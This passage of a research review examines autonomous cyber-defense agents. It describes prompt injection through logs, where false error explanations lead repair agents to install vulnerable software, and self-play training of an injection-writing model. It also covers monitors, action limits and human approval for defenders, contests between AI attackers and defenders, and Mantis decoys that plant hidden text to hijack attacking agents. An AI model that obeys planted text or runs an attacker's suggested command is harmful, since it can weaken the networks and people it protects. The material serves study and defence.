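They also built a simple program to imitate the model, using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time on an undefended classifier, but the actual rate was zero. Results for one model, including these for GPT-4o mini, can therefore be a poor guide to another.

### Do direct commands still work?

Other studies have mixed results on how dangerous direct commands are. *SecureCAI* (2026) reports that direct injection was the most successful of six attack types, with a 91.6% success rate on unprotected models. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that direct commands had almost no effect on Gemini 4 and a smaller model, flash-lite. Differences between the models and the tests probably explain much of the gap.

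The second study ran each case with and without the injected text as a control, because a model's verdict may change for other reasons. About 10% of verdicts did. When the researchers put instructions in every field of the attack's own events that an attacker could write, the instructions caused flash-lite to wrongly close one case and keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and rated the injected cases as malicious, so the injection drew attention to the attack. The researchers call fixed instructions a weak test.

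### Agents that act on what they read

A deceived language model can delay a human analyst by writing a false summary, but one with access to the network can do damage directly. The closest thorough test is by Pasquini and colleagues, who attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT operations. They expect the attack to carry over to security operations, because agents there also investigate alerts by reading logs.

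The attacker sends requests that an application cannot fulfill. The application logs the errors along with text from the requests, and a burst of errors triggers an alert. When the agent investigates, it finds a plausible explanation for the errors and a suggested repair, both written by the attacker. The repair would weaken the system, for example by replacing a program with an older version that has a known vulnerability.

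In this attack, the text offers the agent a quick way to complete its task, and the agent takes it. An ordinary injection, by contrast, tells the agent to abandon its task.

Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of three applications, two types of agent, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. They ran each combination five times, making 180 trials. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of them. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

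The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections in the setting where their own attack had worked best. All ten failed, and in over half of the trials the agent identified the text as malicious. An operator who had tested only standard injections would have concluded that this agent was safe.

The false diagnoses could also mislead a human reviewer. The agents often added accurate details they had found themselves, such as the exact version of the server software, which made the attacker's explanation more convincing.

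*LogJack* (2026) tested agents that debug cloud systems and can run commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 72% of 160 trials but ran a dangerous command in 19%. Claude Opus detected it in 80% and ran a dangerous command in 16%. Detecting an injection is not enough to make an agent safe. In one case, a model recognized the attack, removed part of the injected command and ran the rest. How often detection and a dangerous command occurred in the same trial cannot be determined from these totals.

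Attackers may also have goals other than causing a harmful repair. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists triggering decoy investigations and preventing the agent from reaching any conclusion. Both would waste the defender's effort, as the diversion and the restore loop did in Meijer's experiment.

### Removing the text or limiting the actions

Pasquini and colleagues stopped all of their own attacks by removing the attacker's text before the agent read it. Their tool first sends a marker through every input it can find in an application and checks where the marker appears in the logs. It later replaces any text in those places with a neutral placeholder. The same user name always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see, for example, that one account failed to log in 50 times.

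A tool that replaces outside text in logs with placeholders works only if it finds every place where such text can enter, and if the entries are regular enough for it to recognize. This approach may also suit IT operations better than security. An agent repairing a server rarely needs to know exactly what a visitor typed, but a security analyst may need that text because it contains the attack. Replacing a suspicious web address with a placeholder would remove the injection but could also remove the evidence.

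Another approach is to let the model read the text but restrict what it can do. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender that chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an internet address or stopping a process. The model cannot write its own commands; ordinary software checks the format of the target and builds the command.

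They also put a filter in front of the model. With the filter, the system caught 94.5% of 200 adversarial inputs, compared with 25% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the filter raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, so the researchers recommend it only where a delay is acceptable. Most of the adversarial inputs were harmful requests from general collections, embedded in log entries, so the 94.5% rate may not apply to a false but reasonable-sounding diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues found that their false diagnoses consistently got past three existing injection detectors.

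In a live test with 54 alerts, the defender proposed 41 actions. Of these, 36 were correct proposals to block the attacker's address. In four others, the defender proposed blocking an address when the right response was to disable a stolen account. In the remaining one, it proposed stopping a process but named the wrong target, in a format the software would have rejected. None of the 41 actions took effect, because the researchers had set the system to require human approval.

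The short list of allowed actions prevents an attacker from making the model run arbitrary commands, but it does not ensure that the model picks the right target. An important customer's address has the same format as an attacker's, so a misled model could still block the customer.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Most of these tests use injections that a person wrote in advance or a program generated from a template. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a language model trained to invent new injections through self-play against a group of defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., *GPT-Red*, 2026).

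Each round starts with an ordinary task that includes some outside text, such as answering a question from search results. The attacker writes its own text to go there, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the final text makes the defender do something harmful, such as leaking private data. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent.

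An attacker trained against a single defender often learned only a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers used many defenders with different strengths, as in population training for games. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. Many transferred poorly because the attacker had learned to probe each model and tailor its attack to that model's weaknesses.

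This comparison suggests that many of the injections exploited blind spots in particular models. Other attacks were more general, and imitating a model's own reasoning worked on a wide range of models. A similar comparison is missing for Trident's attackers in CAGE 4.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Resistance to direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in scenarios from a public competition, even though it could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection people had written for that competition. Its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on the hardest attacks and task types that the researchers had kept out of its training.

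These are large improvements, but GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5. It had to adapt to GPT-5.6 by trying attacks on it, without further training. As with the repaired Go programs, an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help them train a stronger attacker, and they say robustness is far from solved.

GPT-Red's training tasks covered web browsing, email, coding and other tool use, but the researchers do not report a test on security logs. Its attacks should still be relevant, because it manipulated a real vending-machine agent by posing as a trusted administrator, a tactic similar to the persona attacks that worked on GPT-4o mini.

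False evidence may be harder to resist than false instructions. A model can learn never to obey commands that appear in a log, but it cannot investigate an intrusion if it ignores the events recorded there. If an entry contains a false explanation for an error, the model has to check that explanation against evidence the attacker could not have written.

Resistance also varies between models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, found that injections compromised an average of 19.6% of attacked runs across 19 models. An operator therefore cannot assume that GPT-5.6's results apply to the model that runs its defender.

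### Could language models replace learned policies?

Language-model defenders performed poorly in early CAGE 4 results. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared a team of five GPT-4o mini defenders with a team trained using KEEP's method. Across several scripted attackers, the language models had an average score of −2,547, compared with −493 for the learned policies. The language-model team also took about 104 times as long to run.

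The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. Their prompt did not mention the reward, and its description of the disruption caused by restoring a machine may have discouraged them from doing so. They also had no option to wait, and CAGE 4 discards orders sent to a busy defender, so many of their actions may have had no effect. But some of the mistakes were their own, such as misreading which teammate had sent a message. Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per scenario, and their models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

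More recent defenders have done better on real machines. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) found that language-model defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario. In one scenario, though, a smaller model detected the intruder quickly but failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

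CAGE 4 cannot measure how vulnerable a language-model defender is to prompt injection. Castro and colleagues' software turns the simulator's data into sentences, and the attacker has no action that adds its own text. A language model could therefore score very well in CAGE 4 and still follow instructions planted in a real log.

Developers can also combine language models with reinforcement learning. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a language model helps shape the rewards while a reinforcement learning defender trains in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2. If the finished policy takes only numerical alerts as input, an attacker cannot give it instructions through text in a log, but could still look for its blind spots.

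## How can an operator rely on a defender that can be exploited?

Even if retraining cannot remove every weakness, an operator can limit the damage when the defender's policy fails. Software around the policy can check for unfamiliar situations, override some choices, cap disruptive actions or send them to a person for approval. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards, but apparently never against an attacker who knew about them, so claims about what such an attacker could do rest mostly on inference.

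### What is in use

Playbooks already automate some responses in production, but learned defenders are much further from routine use. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), Lohn, Knack and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defense system in operation. More than three years later, Rice and colleagues knew of no production defender whose response policy came from reinforcement learning.

Some of the trials closest to real use come from Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a British program that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded until March 2025. Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy contracted to lead the research, wrote the public accounts cited here, so they are not independent. They also contain few measurements.

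According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), one supplier was working with Dstl to install a team of learned defenders on a realistic stand-in for a Royal Navy platform management system. Another defender was installed on a drone system, and its first field trials showed that its responses worked with the drone's systems. Those trials tested integration more than defense. A third defender was due to face the program's first human red team, a group of people who attack a system to test it.

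Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) reports a demonstration on a representative military industrial control system, which the company calls a world first. Neither that article nor Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) gives the red team's results. The new two-year contract is for tools that help people, and perhaps later people working with AI, to understand an attack. This situational awareness is a more cautious goal than automatic response.

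### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A policy trained on a few scripts is least trustworthy in situations those scripts never produced. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a monitor for CAGE 2 that tries to recognize such situations. They recorded a million transitions against B-line and a million against Meander, each consisting of what the defender observed, what it did, and what it observed next. At run time, the monitor flags any transition that is missing from this record or rarer than a chosen threshold.

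With the threshold at zero, the monitor flagged only transitions it had never recorded. It raised an alarm in 15 of 1,000 episodes against Meander and 1 of 1,000 against B-line. With a threshold of one in 100,000, it raised an alarm in all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the 1,000 B-line episodes. The monitor can therefore distinguish new transitions from recorded ones, but it can't usefully flag rare transitions.

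After an alarm, the defender restores the affected machine. It can then change policy if the attacker seems to have changed strategy. Against RedSwitch, which switches from Meander to B-line, the monitor raised an alarm one step after the switch. When the defender restored the machine, each episode had at most two unfamiliar transitions. Without the restore, the network kept moving into new states even after the defender had changed to the right policy. These results are counts of unfamiliar transitions, not of disruptions to the operational server, so it is unclear how much restoring the machine protected the network.

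They also removed the B-line policy, so B-line became an unknown attacker. The monitor still detected the switch, but the defender had no suitable policy to change to, and many more transitions were unfamiliar.

An attacker who knew about the monitor could try to stay within familiar transitions. The monitor checks one step at a time, so it might miss an unusual plan made of ordinary steps, such as the diversion that Meijer's attacker learned. The attacker could also cause harmless but unfamiliar activity, since every alarm makes the defender restore something. Samaddar and colleagues want unfamiliar situations to go to human experts, which would avoid needless restores but take longer.

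### Behavior trees and new attacker abilities

A behavior tree is a branching list of checks and actions that a program works through from the top at every step. The tree that Potteiger and colleagues used in 2024 first checks whether the attacker's strategy has changed and picks a matching policy. It then chooses whether to investigate, set up a decoy, or evict the intruder. An operator can see which branch is active, so the agent's decisions are easier to follow than those of a single neural network. But the tree can only choose among policies that someone has already trained.

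In October 2026, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* instead used a behavior tree to reward an attacker in training for each stage of an intrusion it completes. The defender then retrains against the trained attacker. Both steps happen before deployment, so the method can prepare an update but is not a run-time safeguard.

The researchers also let the CAGE 2 attacker flood a machine with traffic and use a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. The table shows the return of a CAGE 2 version of KEEP against the trained attackers and the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server.

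| Attacker's abilities | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) |
| Flooding added | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) |
| Stealthy exploit added | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) |
| Both added | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) |

After retraining against the attacker with both abilities, KEEP did only a little worse against the old scripts. Its return fell from −14.9 to −21.2 against B-line and from −16.8 to −18.8 against Meander. However, the researchers did not train a new attacker against the retrained defender, a test that the repaired Go programs often failed. They also had to know about the new abilities in advance and design the tree by hand.

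With only the original abilities, an attacker trained against Cardiff University's winning CAGE 2 defender disrupted the server in 66% of steps, while one trained the same way against KEEP never disrupted it. Cardiff's defender therefore probably has a serious blind spot, although the scripted attackers B-line and Meander never disrupted the server. An operator choosing between the two defenders would learn more from this test than from their scores against the scripts.

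### Inferring what the attacker just did

A defender might respond better if it knew what the attacker was doing. In June 2026, Samaddar and colleagues trained a set of neural networks to infer the attacker's hidden action. The first network takes two successive observations and the defender's action, and produces a code for whatever the attacker did in between. The second network predicts the later observation using that code, so the code must contain useful information about the attack. Further networks learn to reproduce the code and translate it into a named action and target, using labels from the simulator.

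The system correctly inferred the attacker's last action and the machine involved 95% of the time against B-line, 78% against Meander and 84% against RedSwitch. When it had to identify only the subnet, it was right at least 95% of the time. It does not forecast the attacker's next action, although a good guess about the last one might help with a forecast.

The defender does not yet use these inferences to choose its actions, and Samaddar and colleagues leave that step to future work. If a defender did rely on them, an attacker could make moves that resemble the start of one plan while carrying out another. The method also needs labeled examples of the attacker's behavior, which an operator would not have for a new attacker.

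### Changing priorities without retraining

A trained policy protects what its reward measured, which may not be what the operator cares about today. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (October 2026) adjusts a finished policy by mixing its action probabilities with those of a second policy:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) · π_trained(a | o) + α · π_priority(a | o)

The second policy favors actions that protect what the operator has prioritized. The trained policy has full control when α = 0, and the second policy has full control when α = 1. An adaptive version sets α to 1 while the defender observes an attack on a prioritized server, and to 0 otherwise.

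The researchers tested this in a modified CAGE 2 that includes database, front-end and authentication servers, which the ordinary reward ignores. The attacker wanders through the network and targets these three servers. In the table, the return measures how well the defender protects the rest of the network, and the damage score measures successful attacks on the three servers (lower is better).

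| Defender | Return, priority on confidentiality | Damage | Return, priority on availability | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | −3,199 | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained policy | −588 | 0.61 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Equal mixture | −991 | 0.29 | −1,947 | 0.15 |
| Priority policy alone | −3,648 | 0.27 | −5,492 | 0.09 |
| Adaptive | −970 | 0.28 | −1,842 | 0.08 |

The trained policy did nothing for the three servers because its training did not reward protecting them. The adaptive version protected them and sacrificed much less to do so than the priority policy alone. On a network of 46 machines, though, even the adaptive version could perform badly. With availability as the priority, its return was −11,206, compared with −8,343 for a defender that only monitored. It did protect this larger network's nine prioritized servers, but its restores and its neglect of other machines probably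 lowered the ordinary score by more than that protection raised it.

The adaptive rule responds one step late because it must observe an attack first. An informed attacker can also use an obvious diversion by attacking a prioritized server, waiting for the defender to switch, and then attacking the operational server. The tests included attackers that the defender had not trained against, but all of them followed fixed scripts.

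### Limits on costly actions

An operator can also enforce a hard limit outside the policy, such as a maximum number of restores per machine. The limit holds however badly the policy behaves, so it addresses the restore loop, in which an attacker keeps breaking into a machine that the defender keeps restoring.

Under CAGE 2's original penalties, restoring an ordinary machine loses the defender 1 point and avoids a 0.1-point penalty for each step it keeps the intruder out, so a restore is wasteful if the intruder returns two steps later. Limiting the defender to one restore every 30 steps would cut the number of restores in a 100-step episode from nearly 50 to four. Even if the intruder then held the machine for the whole episode, the defender would lose only 10 points for the intrusion.

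The same limit would be dangerous on a server, where the defender loses 1 point for each step an intruder is present and the intruder may be one move away from the operational server. Limits should therefore be looser where an intrusion does more harm. An attacker who knew the interval could return right after each restore and be safe until the interval ended, but the operator could vary the interval at random.

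A limit does not necessarily ruin a good defense. Rice and colleagues' defender with perfect information was kept to a 30-step interval and still did well against Wrecker. But Wrecker is a fixed attacker, so it could not take advantage of the interval.

Rice and colleagues also tested a scripted rule whose Restores were right 65% of the time, compared with 46% for KEEP's. When the rule sent orders without waiting for defenders to be free, it finished 333 points behind KEEP, almost entirely because of the penalty for each order. An accuracy requirement alone would not have caught this problem, so the operator also needs to limit the number of orders.

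### When should a person approve an action?

Human approval can stop a needless restore, but the intruder keeps working while the defender waits. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, r the cost of a restore, c the cost of leaving an intruder in place for one step, and T the number of steps a person takes to decide. Acting at once costs r for every alert. If the person always decides correctly, waiting costs p(cT + r) on average, so approval is cheaper when

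T < r(1 − p) / (pc)

Of the machines flagged by Rice and colleagues' alert-based supervisor, 28% were compromised. If the same share of alerts is real, then with CAGE 2's penalties, approval is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 2.6 steps on a server or about 26 steps on an ordinary machine. The limit for ordinary machines is too high because an intruder uses them to reach more important ones. Meijer's attacker needed at most 25 steps to disrupt the operational server when nobody intervened.

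Human approval is more useful when an attacker can raise false alerts. If only 10% of alerts are real, a fully automatic defender makes nine needless restores for every useful one, and requiring approval on a server becomes worthwhile if it takes fewer than nine steps. But the extra alerts also slow down the person giving approval, much as they overloaded the analysts in Shah and colleagues' simulated security center. Approval therefore reduces the harm an attacker can do by fooling the policy, but lets the attacker delay needed restores by flooding the approval queue.

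Human reviewers can also approve the wrong action, especially when it comes with a diagnosis as convincing as the false ones in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. They need evidence that the attacker could not have written, and enough time to check it.

Both problems are easier to manage if whether the defender needs approval depends on the action. It could investigate and set up decoys on its own, briefly isolate an important server while a person reviews the case, and wait for approval before wiping anything. This arrangement would still need testing against an attacker who tries to trigger as many isolations as possible.

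### What the CETaS and CSET reports recommended

Lohn and colleagues' 2023 report was a joint project of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute and CSET, a policy research organization at Georgetown University. Each center published an edition, so the two reports represent one position. The work drew on literature reviews and 23 interviews with people in government, academia, defense research and industry, as well as international legal experts.

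The report expected full autonomy to take years. Most of the people consulted considered partial autonomy a necessary step on the way. In the full version, a defender makes high-stakes decisions within authorized bounds, while people design, test and audit it. The report lists six requirements for a trustworthy system:

- It adapts to new threats.
- It keeps logs of its decisions and the reasons for them.
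- People can redirect it or shut it down.
- People can see what it is doing and how well.
- Nobody can leak, steal or compromise it.
- It works on real networks that differ from its training environment.

Later research has made some of these requirements look harder to meet. For example, a person's order to redirect a busy defender could have no effect, as happened with many of the supervisor's orders in CAGE 4. Secrecy also matters more now that *Trident* has shown how much an attacker can gain by practicing against a frozen defender.

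Lohn and colleagues recommended larger simulations, shared data, more competitions, and test ranges. Work on several of these has progressed. CAGE 4 is larger than CAGE 2 and has a team of defenders. In ARCD, the contractor QinetiQ built a virtual test range and evaluated defenders that other companies had trained. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* argues that autonomous defenders need robust testing and evaluation before anyone adopts them.

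The report also discussed whether defenders need attacker agents to train against, and recommended limits on what those attackers can do and tight controls on their spread. Evidence since then strongly favors using trained attackers, at least for testing, because scripted ones missed many failures. Controlling attacker agents now looks less practical, because *Trident* used small, publicly available language models.

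The report also recommended setting thresholds for capability and trustworthiness that a defender must meet before it can make decisions at a given level of risk, and compared these to the levels of autonomy for self-driving vehicles. A threshold should include the worst result from several attackers trained against the complete system, with its monitor, limits and approval rules switched on. A threshold based on returns against scripted attackers would now be hard to justify.

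### Is an imperfect defender better than none?

Operators have good reason to deploy a defender despite its weaknesses, because intruders can do serious damage before a person responds. Lohn and colleagues give the example of HermeticWiper, destructive software that Russia used against Ukraine in February 2022. Engineers analyzed it within hours, but it was still disabling computers at least a month later. A defender that immediately contained even some of the infected machines could have been valuable.

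Simulations also show that a defender can prevent a lot of harm even when it is exploited. Meijer's defender prevented disruption of the operational server in most episodes, and H-MARL Expert lost far fewer points against *Trident* than a team that did nothing lost against the weaker default attacker. An operator who rejected these defenders for their blind spots, and had no other response, would have been worse off.

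The argument is strongest where nobody else can respond in time, for example on a drone or a ship with no security staff aboard. Frazer-Nash argues more broadly that AI-driven attacks will soon outpace the limited number of human defenders. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the shortage of time is a real problem. Lohn and colleagues, however, say that autonomy is unnecessary where speed is not the main limit or existing defenses already work.

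Automatic action can also be worse than doing nothing. In CyGym, the fixed schedule of scans and resets left the defender much worse off than no defense would have, and one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' language-model defenders locked itself out of its own network. These failures are reasons to limit a defender's actions before giving it more freedom.

In most organizations, the realistic alternative to a learned defender is a playbook and a security team. A playbook is also a fixed policy, so an attacker can learn what triggers it and provoke needless responses. To choose between the two, an operator would need to train a separate attacker against each, with the same restore limits and approval delays, and compare the damage.

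## What happens when AI attackers meet AI defenders?

Most attackers trained against network defenders exist only inside a simulator. General-purpose language models can now break into networks of virtual machines running real operating systems, without human help. Some experimental defenders run on the same models, but few tests have put the two sides against each other.

### Breaking into a hardened network

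The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on cyber ranges, practice networks for attack exercises. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in, but had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

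*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives details from the technical report. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for its Windows systems, and had to recover a form of the administrator's password for the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Endpoint protection software ran on the network, but no security team, human or AI, responded to its alerts. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first compromising the machines at the network's edge. The result therefore shows that the models can find a way through strong fixed defenses, but not how they would do against a defender that evicts them and changes passwords.

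Progress has been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended AISI range, though AISI counted only 3 successes in 10 attempts.

### Tests with an active AI defender

In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, language-model defenders reduced attackers' success rates from 41–100% without a defender to 0–55%. On a military network of 15 machines, a Claude Opus 4.6 defender contained the attacker in 48 minutes without losing a machine. On an enterprise network, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%.

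In *Synthetic APTs*, several of the same researchers then ran 20 more contests on two such networks (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026). They used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker each time and told it to imitate one of five state-linked hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one made by Alias Robotics, where many of the researchers work. The defender had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten firewall rules before the attacker arrived. Each contest lasted about six hours, including that head start.

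The attacker won all 10 contests on the enterprise network, taking between 2 and 12 machines. It won none of the 10 contests on the military network. Neither the defender's model nor the group the attacker imitated changed who won, so the network seems to have mattered more than either agent.

The military result may be weak evidence of how well the defenders performed, though. In the earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours to compromise the military network fully, compared with four for the enterprise network. In these contests, the attackers had only five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating the same scans. But every contest included a defender, so there was no control run showing how far an unopposed attacker would have got in the same time.

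In 8 of the 10 enterprise contests, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing its machines, and used it to control them. Nothing in the descriptions of the hacking groups suggested this tactic. A defender that can repair any machine needs privileged access to all of them, which makes its tools worth attacking even if its policy has no blind spots.

These attackers had never practiced against the defenders they met. Trident's attackers had practiced against their defenders, but only in simulators. A test could combine the two approaches by letting a current model practice against a copy of the defender, then attack a hardened network while that defender is active. It would also need matching runs without the defender and a count of how often the defender disrupted ordinary users.

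### Who has to commit first?

When an operator freezes a policy and deploys it, the attacker can look for the best response to it. Committing first harms the defender much less if it commits to a well-chosen random mixture, such as the 40/60 mixture of D1 and D2 in the first section's example. Randomness alone isn't enough. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both choose actions at random, but nobody chose their probabilities to withstand a best response.

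The attacker is sometimes committed to a fixed plan too. Trident's program cannot be rewritten during an episode, whereas a language-model attacker can change its plan after each failure.

The layout of a network is also a commitment, and it can favor the defender. If the military network really was harder to attack, its designers had helped the defender before either agent started. An operator may gain more from separating important machines than from improving the defense agent's policy, because the separation still works when the agent makes a mistake.

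### Who can rehearse?

An attacker who obtains a copy of a commercial defender can practice against it in private. Han and colleagues showed that an attacker without a copy can practice on a substitute, so keeping the defender's policy secret gives limited protection. Neither the copy nor the substitute includes the customer's network, so the details of that network are also worth protecting.

The operator has the opposite problem, since it knows its own network but not the attacker. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing fixes after an intrusion. Language models propose a fix, such as a new firewall rule, and apply it to an emulated network that runs the software of real firewalls, switches and routers. The system then replays the original attack and checks that ordinary connections still work.

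Of 1,782 attempted fixes, 46.7% hindered the attack without breaking those connections, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools. Adding approved fixes one after another blocked 52% of the attack's steps, with no further gain after the fourth. Frydman and colleagues kept the attacker unchanged so that they could attribute any improvement to a fix. They therefore did not test whether an attacker could find a way around the fixes.

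If intruders use widely available models, defenders can rehearse against the same models. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 runs on a network like Zero Energy would total about $17,000, which many large organizations could afford. Defenders would also need a realistic copy of their network and permission to use a model without its normal safeguards.

### How fast can each side change?

AISI measures attack ability partly by the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. That is nearly a sixfold increase in a year, and newer models have exceeded the trend. A defender that passed a test against the best attacker in April might face a much stronger attacker by December.

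Better models can help defenders too, but operators have more reason than attackers to update slowly. A faulty response can shut down the operator's own network, while a faulty attack usually just wastes the attacker's time. Frydman and colleagues say that designing and checking a fix for an observed attacker typically takes weeks of expert work. Systems like theirs could shorten that, though a person would still decide what to deploy.

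*Towards Causal Models for Adversary Distractions* (2021) describes automated attackers as "noisy and fast" and reports that Caldera, a MITRE tool that imitates intruders, could move from one machine to the next in under 30 seconds. No person could approve a response to every move at that speed. On Zero Energy, by contrast, the median successful run took many hours. Hardening a network may therefore give people time to respond, if somebody notices the intrusion.

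### What does a failed attempt cost?

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker permanently evicted with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + d)

If p is 5% and nobody evicts the attacker, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If d is also 5%, the chance of success falls to one half, and if d is 20%, it falls to one fifth. A test without active defenders effectively sets d to zero, which favors a persistent attacker. AISI acknowledged this kind of gap in its earlier ranges, which had neither active defenders nor a penalty for setting off alerts.

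In real organizations, d can also be low. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human testers from the US cybersecurity agency gained control of the Windows domain at both organizations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organizations are a small sample, but the case shows that containing the first attempt doesn't necessarily end an attack.

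Models may also learn to keep d low by avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, in a suite that includes evasion, network attacks and finding software flaws. Evading a detector in a separate exercise is easier to measure than staying hidden from a defender that investigates and changes the network, so the score doesn't give a value for d.

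### Does one weakness work against every customer?

If many customers install the same trained defender unchanged, as the customer in Meijer's scenario does, an attacker can find a weakness once and reuse it against all of them. This could make a long search worthwhile even if attacking any single victim would not justify it.

A simple calculation shows when variety helps. Suppose n customers are evenly divided among k different defenders. An attack that works on one defender also works on a share t of the customers who use the others. It then reaches

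n × [1/k + t(1 − 1/k)]

customers. With 1,000 customers and 10 defenders, that is 100 customers if the attack never transfers, but 550 if t is one half. Variety helps much less when attacks transfer well.

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks that work against one defender also work against others. Han and colleagues' false readings and the hand-written attacker Wrecker each worked against more than one defender, but many of GPT-Red's injections transferred poorly between language models. Using a variety of defenders should therefore protect most against attacks that exploit the quirks of one policy, and little against a strategy that is better in general.

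A vendor could give each customer a separately trained policy, but there seems to be no published measurement of how often an attack on one copy of a network defender works on a retrained one. Separate policies would also multiply the vendor's work, since each needs its own testing against trained attackers.

### Exploiting the attacker

An AI attacker is also a policy that responds to what it observes, and the defender controls much of what it observes. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a defense called Mantis that exploits this. Mantis sets up a decoy that looks easy to break into, such as a badly configured file server. Once the attacker breaks in, the decoy's reply includes text meant for the attacking language model and hidden from anyone looking at the screen.

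Mantis has two versions. One leads the attacking agent into an endless tree of fake folders, which wastes the attacker's time and increases its model bill. The other persuades the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Text that presented the next step as a way to finish the intrusion worked better than a direct order to ignore previous instructions. A similar approach later misled the IT operations agents described above.

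The researchers tested three open-source attack agents, mainly using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three deliberately vulnerable machines. They repeated each setup 10 times and allowed the attacker up to 30 rounds. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the setup. With it, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its own goal in about 95%. When Mantis used the fake file server, its counterattack worked in 148 of 150 runs.

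Most of Mantis's failures occurred when an agent made a mistake while attacking the decoy, gave up on it and turned to the real service. Pasquini and colleagues chose easy targets partly to make the test harder for Mantis, since an attacker can quickly find the real weakness on such a machine. But the models date from 2024, and the agents had no special protection against prompt injection. Training has since made some models much more resistant to it, so the 95% rate may not apply to current attackers.

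The researchers acknowledge that the counterattack also raises legal and ethical problems. The defender might break into an innocent person's computer that the intruder had hijacked. The fake folders avoid this problem, although an attacker could get around them by limiting how long its agent explores.

Decoys can also mislead attackers that don't use language models. In 72 trial intrusions, researchers had Caldera use three planning methods to steal or encrypt files on a small Windows network. They compared three kinds of file-based deception with no deception. Each kind hindered the planners, by making more of their actions fail or by giving them more information to process.

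The researchers also trained a reinforcement learning attacker in a simulated version of the network. One deception blocked the folder where the attacker collected files before stealing them. The attacker lost most of its reward, but it learned to abandon the theft and finished in fewer steps. The deception still protected the files but no longer wasted the attacker's time.

The same strategic factors can therefore work against an attacker. If many intruders use the same public model, a defender can test text on that model and reuse whatever misleads it. The advantage lasts until the attackers notice and retrain or switch models. Operators should treat planted text as an extra obstacle and still fix the underlying weakness.

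### Should researchers publish attack agents?

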